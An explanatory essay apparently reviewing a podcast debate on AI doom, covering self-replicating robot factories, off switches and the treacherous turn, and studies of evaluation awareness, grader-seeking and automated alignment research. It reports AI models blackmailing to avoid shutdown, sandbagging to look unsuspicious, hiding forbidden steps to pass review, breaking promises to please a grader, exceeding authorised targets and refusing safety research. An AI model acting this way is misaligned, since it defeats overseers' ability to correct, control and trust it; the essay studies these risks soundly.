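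Another reader doubted that a small shop could manage without the huge range of alloys that industry uses. Feynman thought about six would do, just as four sizes of screw would. Others objected to the cost, since manufacturers use plastics and specialised machines because they're cheaper. He replied that he could accept some waste because he was aiming for speed. A full-size robot machine shop would take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years there would be 100 tonnes of full-size shops, compared with 50,000 tonnes of Autofacs.

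The most practical objection came from someone whose former employer had spent over a decade trying to automate its machining. People still had to change worn cutting tools and clear tangles of metal shavings, sometimes every 15 minutes. Feynman answered that the Autofacs could share each solution, so people would have to solve each problem only once. But new problems per machine would have to fall faster than the number of machines rose, which he called "a hope and only a hope".

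He proposed all this as a use for AI below human level, to provide material abundance and so weaken the case for building anything smarter. But in another reply, evidently also his, he called the plan infeasible unless the AI was close to human level or above it. The post ends with a joke about handing the machines over to AI: "I'm sure it will be fine." He didn't mention the Autofac to Shapira, so applying it to his doom scenario is an inference. It's a natural one because the scenario begins with robots that build robots, and a superintelligence could presumably solve the problem of tangled shavings.

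### Why ten years and not five?

On these numbers, ten years looks slow. After 50 doublings, or five years, there would be about 10¹⁵ Autofacs, enough to cover the planet in two layers, and people would have run out of farmland long before then. At three kilowatts each, the Autofacs would use about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, as much as Feynman's black Earth would radiate at 300 degrees.

Feynman didn't explain the difference, but the starter packs suggest one reason. A system can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential part, and a chip factory takes years to build. Somebody also has to design the first machine. Feynman expected that to be "a large project and many years of effort", though a superintelligence might need much less.

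His ten years would be enough even if growth were far slower than this. If AIs took over today's industry and doubled it every year, after ten years it would use about 1,000 times as much energy as humanity does now. The waste heat alone would come to about 40 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

The world economy currently takes more than 20 years to double, and no country has ever sustained growth of 100 percent a year. The best reason to think such growth could happen is that robots could build more robots. If automated industry could double every year, Feynman's ten-year timeline is worth taking seriously, with or without nanotechnology, but ten years is far too short at anything like historical growth rates.

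### Has the point of no return passed?

If the end were ten years away, there would be less than ten years to act. After one year there would be about 1,000 Autofacs, weighing 50 tonnes in total, and an army could destroy them in an afternoon, but after three years there would be a billion.

Shapira suggested that if everyone suddenly understood the danger, it wouldn't be too late to press the stop button. Feynman replied, "Oh, absolutely not," which could mean either that it wasn't too late or that he disagreed. Shapira took it as agreement and asked when the point of no return would come. Feynman said it "may already have passed", and that people can recognise it only afterwards. He was sure it would have passed once more than one superintelligence was running more than one autonomous factory system, though he still gave a substantial chance that somebody would fix things in a way he didn't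 understand.

He can hold both views because Shapira was asking about a hypothetical world in which everyone had changed their mind. People may still be physically able to stop but have no realistic chance of agreeing to do it in time.

Some people who expect superintelligence very soon still think there is time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants to pause work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until security and alignment catch up. He would have little reason to want that if he thought it was too late.

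### The lever on the wall

Shapira also asked why people couldn't switch the AIs off if the situation got out of control. Feynman said there is no single switch, because the AIs run in many data centres. He said each data centre has a big lever on the wall that cuts the power, but it's in a locked room, and the company would normally move the AI elsewhere before the power went off.

He put more weight on the companies' incentives. If a chief executive decided to stop, he said, "the board of directors is not gonna stand for that", and it would appoint someone who wanted to keep the company alive. In the closest real case, in November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were on their way out.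 The episode showed how hard it is to act against people who want a company to keep going, although the board wasn't trying to switch off an AI.

OpenAI provided another example in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company described how it was using AI to speed up its research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned of the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He presumably wanted companies to slow down together because one that stopped alone would fall behind.

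These incentives might keep companies from stopping by themselves, but a government might still be able to make them stop. Feynman had named government action as a caveat to his own 2024 forecast. He also conceded to Shapira that AIs still run in "reasonably well confined areas". A government that wanted to close the largest data centres would know where to find them, but Feynman doubts that the AIs would give it a reason to act.

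"If the AI can still be shut off, it will be very nice," Feynman said. "It's not stupid." An AI that knows people can still stop it has good reason to be cautious until it has spread out and has its own robots, factories and willing employees. AI researchers call the moment when it stops pretending the treacherous turn. Feynman expects the AI to use persuasion and apparent accidents, rather than suddenly change from helpful to monstrous as in the usual version. If he's right, people might not notice the turn, and years of good behaviour would be little evidence of what the AI will do next.

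Waiting is risky for an AI too. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that waits may be replaced by one with different goals. In Feynman's own scenario it also has rivals, any of which might act first. These risks give a misaligned AI a reason to act before it's ready, which makes a failed attempt more likely. A failed attempt might frighten a government into acting while the off switches still work.

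## How hard alignment is, and whether good behaviour would last

An AI has a reason to bide its time only if it wants something that people would try to prevent. Feynman once thought it would be very hard to build an AI without such goals, but he told Shapira that alignment now looks "a lot more possible than I imagined it being". He hadn't expected chatbots to discuss morality as well as Claude does, and he was impressed by how far AI had come "without gross misalignment". He credits the people who train the models, since he doesn't think AIs "come out aligned automatically".

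### Why good answers don't reassure him

Shapira said he already trusts Claude's moral advice more than the average person's, and asked Feynman to suppose that in two years it could outdo any professor. "The question is not how well it answers, the question is how it behaves," Feynman replied. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly argues that an AI can answer an ethics test the way its developers want without having human values.

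Shapira thought an AI's actions would come from the same reasoning as its advice, so people who approved of one could expect to approve of the other. Feynman thinks actions are harder because they usually leave somebody worse off. He says an AI that only answers theoretical questions "can do great", but one that has to accomplish things will upset people, and it will get better at "squishing people" as it gets better at accomplishing things.

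This alone doesn't lead him to predict doom. Governments and large companies often make some people worse off without coming close to killing everyone. A well-aligned AI could likewise knock down a few houses for a railway and compensate the owners. Feynman expects much worse because he imagines several AIs working against each other, each with a reason to accept more harm than it otherwise would.

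He also expects developers to align their AIs with the interests of rival organisations. His examples were the Chinese Communist Party, the Republican Party and OpenAI as a corporation. Even if every developer succeeded, the AIs would have different goals and could still squeeze people out by competing for resources.

Finally, training leaves AIs with motives that nobody chose. If you ask Claude for a random number, Feynman said, it picks from a small set, and nobody knows why it prefers those numbers. It may be because people have favourite random numbers too, and Claude learned from what people write. That would still partly support his point, because Anthropic presumably never decided that Claude should have favourites.

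A harmless habit is very different from a dangerous goal. To connect the two, MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped them until they invented junk food. In the same way, an AI's goals might match its developers' wishes during training and diverge from them once it has options it never had before. The comparison is good evidence that this can happen, but we can't tell from it how often the result would be deadly.

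### The chatbot and the magic wand

Shapira had worked out a different scenario with Jim Babcock, a LessWrong team member and earlier guest. In it, Claude's successors stay friendly and their reasoning keeps impressing us. But people want more, such as better businesses or a space programme, and the friendly AI can't deliver it alone. So people and the friendly AI together turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an AI's attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well.

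They end up with a black box that is very good at producing the outcome they asked for, but nobody understands how it does so. Shapira compares it to a magic wand, or to a genie who grants your wish and kills your family because you forgot to mention them. The friendly AI can't protect them, because the black box deceives it too.

It isn't obvious why a friendly, brilliant AI would take this risk. Shapira answered that its power would otherwise be very limited. That's believable if it has rivals, and well-meaning human developers already train AI on outcomes without fully understanding the results.

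Feynman called this "pretty much what I see as the mainline scenario", only worse, with several such systems working against each other. Shapira then raised a reply he hears from alignment researchers at AI companies. They expect to have millions of friendly AIs that think about alignment at least as well as von Neumann could, and they expect these AIs to solve the problem. Feynman responded with his point about rival masters, and Shapira objected, "that seems like you're changing the objection." Shapira's complaint was that Feynman had first argued that people and Claude couldn't control the black box, and was now arguing that they could control it but couldn't agree on its goals. Feynman said he was confused.

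Feynman had switched objections without abandoning the old one. The researchers assume in their reply that AI solves the technical problem, and anyone who accepts that for the sake of argument has to look for other dangers. Feynman had mentioned competing systems before Shapira brought up the reply, and soon afterwards he said that AIs would have motives of their own as well as the ones we give them.

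A fairer complaint is that he never said how much of his 43 percent comes from each problem. Suppose that somebody builds superintelligence and that failed alignment always means doom. Let a be the chance that alignment fails, and b the chance that competition squeezes people out even though it succeeds. Then:

0.43 = a + (1 − a)b

Feynman said that doom is "largely" avoided if people manage to keep AIs aligned all the way up to superintelligence. If "largely" means four times out of five, b is 0.2 and a is about 0.29. Failed alignment then accounts for 29 of the 43 percentage points in his estimate of doom, and competition between well-aligned AIs accounts for 14. He talks most about competition, but on these numbers most of the doom would involve AIs that are also misaligned.

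Shapira had asked Yudkowsky about this earlier the same day, and reports that he rejects the idea of a friendly von Neumann altogether. Yudkowsky thinks Claude can handle an exam question but would do worse than he would if the question had enough detail to make it really think. He expects that by the time an AI could think that well, something else in its training would have taken over, and it wouldn't be "the kind of friendly Claude you're used to". One reason to expect this, according to MIRI, is that solving long, difficult problems requires an AI to keep working around obstacles, including people who try to correct it or switch it off.

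AI has since overtaken the best mathematicians at some kinds of problems, and the chatbots people use haven't become openly hostile. This counts slightly against Yudkowsky's view, but proving theorems is a narrower skill than the general ability to think well that he had in mind.

### What host and guest both assume

Shapira and Feynman share three premises that make all these stories possible. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Feynman said he was "willing to believe that any intelligence can want to do anything", and Shapira added that an AI built to produce business results will go on producing them without ever coming to appreciate people. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible. Developers try hard to build friendly ones, and we can't infer from the thesis how likely they are to fail.

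Convergent instrumental goals are aims that help with almost any final goal. Feynman's example was gathering resources, and staying switched on is another. An AI doesn't need a survival instinct to pursue such goals. MIRI points to the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about chess but changes its plan as soon as its opponent gets in the way.

Both men also see deception as an ordinary means to an end. An AI doesn't have to be designed to lie if lying helps it finish a task. "It is how we talk to people," Feynman said, and any system that operates in the world will care about the impression it gives. Shapira mentioned a model that resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He attributed the test to OpenAI, but the best-known one is Anthropic's. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example, in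 which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained answers it had no permission to see, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Reasons an AI might spare us anyway

Some of Shapira's other guests think a superintelligence would leave people alone even if nobody had aligned it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, a superintelligence might discover those truths and act on them. Feynman allows that universal moral principles may exist, but says we don't know them or how to find them. Shapira doubts that an AI would care, and said the true morality might turn out to be that killing humans is awesome. ("Well, probably not that one," said Feynman.)

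Shapira's first point is the stronger one. Even if moral realism is correct, it might not help us, because people sometimes do things they know are wrong, and an AI might too.

Elon Musk hopes that a maximally curious, truth-seeking AI would keep humanity because we're interesting. Feynman asked why it wouldn't rearrange our atoms into something more interesting. Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who had also been a guest on the show, makes the case in more detail. He argues that billions of connected people are the most complex thing ever to exist, and that an AI would have plenty of other planets to use. Feynman thought this might be correct. He said an AI could build something more complicated than us, but it would lack our thousands of years of history, so "we have to hope that the AI is interested in history."

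Feynman gives only a very small probability to an AI sparing humanity because it finds us interesting. Shapira calls this wishful thinking, and I think that's fair, since an AI could learn most of our history from records and study a few thousand people instead of eight billion. Being interesting to researchers also doesn't protect laboratory mice from harm. The argument is strongest for an AI that already has the rest of the solar system, because it would give up so little by sparing the Earth that even mild curiosity might be enough.

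### The test Claude passed

Feynman raised his estimate because Claude's rate of proposing "evil courses of action" had suddenly dropped to zero, which he put down to Claude having become smart enough to spot a test. He didn't name the version, but the best match is in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model in September 2025.

Anthropic uses a set of invented scenarios that tempt a model to do harm for its own ends. In one, the model works as an assistant at a company and learns that it can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing the chief technology officer. Others tempt it to sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts on each model, half with extended reasoning. Earlier Claude models consistently crossed ethical lines, but Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions only twice, both times without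 extended reasoning.

Those 26,000 clean results would put the true rate below about one in 8,700, with 95 percent confidence, if they were independent. They aren't, because the prompts are variations on a few stories, and a model that recognizes one version as a test will probably recognize most of them. Anthropic withheld the full results of these tests from its report on its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for that reason, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

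Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute found that it mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found a rate of 58 percent, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5, compared with rates of up to 12 percent in other models, but couldn't rule out that this was partly because it recognised the tests.

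Anthropic then tested Feynman's explanation fairly directly. It suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that represented a scenario as fake, so that the model would treat the scenario as real. Misbehaviour increased in some tests. But even in the worst case, the model was no more misaligned than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, and in most cases it did better. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only part of the improvement. When the model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful requests rather than pursuing goals of its own.

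In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside reader, also thought that test awareness wasn't the main cause. He pointed out that the model had improved even in tests it had no way to distinguish from ordinary use.

So Feynman was about half right. Claude had learned to behave better when it suspected a test, but it also seems to have become better behaved in general. When the UK institute asked it to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as earlier models, so it hadn't clearly become better at spotting tests. It was more likely to bring the subject up, which Anthropic thinks may come from training it on similar scenarios. Feynman's explanation of his update mentions the damage to the tests but leaves out the good news that Claude's behaviour seems to have improved.

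Feynman once considered using the same effect to control AI, by finding the pattern in an AI's mind that meant somebody was watching and turning it "all the way up" so that the AI would always behave. Anthropic's experiment, which turned a related pattern down, suggests that this could work for a while. Feynman gave up on the idea because he thought a smart enough AI would realise it was deluded and fix the delusion, or build another AI without it.

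A similar drop happened in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI may have fixed particular failures without fixing the underlying problem. It cites tests by the UK institute in which Astra still took malicious actions in simulated environments up to 12 percent of the time when its permission to use the internet was unclear.

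### Learning to please the grader

Shapira's story holds only if outcome-based training teaches an AI to pursue its score at the expense of what people want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The tendency is hard to detect because a model that acts to satisfy its grader (the program that scores it) looks the same as one that acts to satisfy its developers whenever the same behaviour would satisfy both.

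The researchers therefore trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader's standards conflicted with those of OpenAI's leadership. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while the leadership insists on honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and later choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

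A version from early in the run broke its promise 40 percent of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24 percent if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. Its honesty had come to depend almost entirely on what it thought would score well. The late version was already breaking its promises at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any of the invented documents, so they hardly made it less honest.

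The same thing happened with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions followed the grader more than the early ones did. Much less changed when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up EU law. The trend wasn't uniform, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

This is good evidence for the first half of Shapira's story. However, the o3 versions had no safety training, so the study doesn't show how well such training would limit the tendency. Breaking a promise about a file editor is also very different from killing your family. But the result raises a problem for Feynman's rule that what matters is how a system behaves, because a model that pursues a high score will behave perfectly for as long as it predicts that good behaviour earns one.

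### Could AI solve the problem for us?

AI companies reply that millions of automated researchers will work out alignment, and there is some evidence for this too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes teams of agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, that worked on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Each team had up to 48 hours to invent training methods, test them and build on one another's results. All ten failures became significantly less common, and the improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

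The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person, so there will be many more of them. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

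Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step so that their method would pass review. This is a small-scale version of Shapira's magic wand, with the friendly AI holding it. The researchers could catch the cheating because they had chosen problems with clear scores and could inspect the code.

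Much of alignment has no such scores, so somebody has to judge which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make that judgement, using 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Almost every model's results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models at general agent tasks.

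With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Before discussing the proposals, the experts agreed with one another only about 53 percent of the time, and Baig and colleagues had to keep just the clearest cases to reach 77 percent. If experts can barely agree on what good safety research looks like, it will be hard to train an AI to recognise it.

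AI might also refuse to help. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, four leading models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research.
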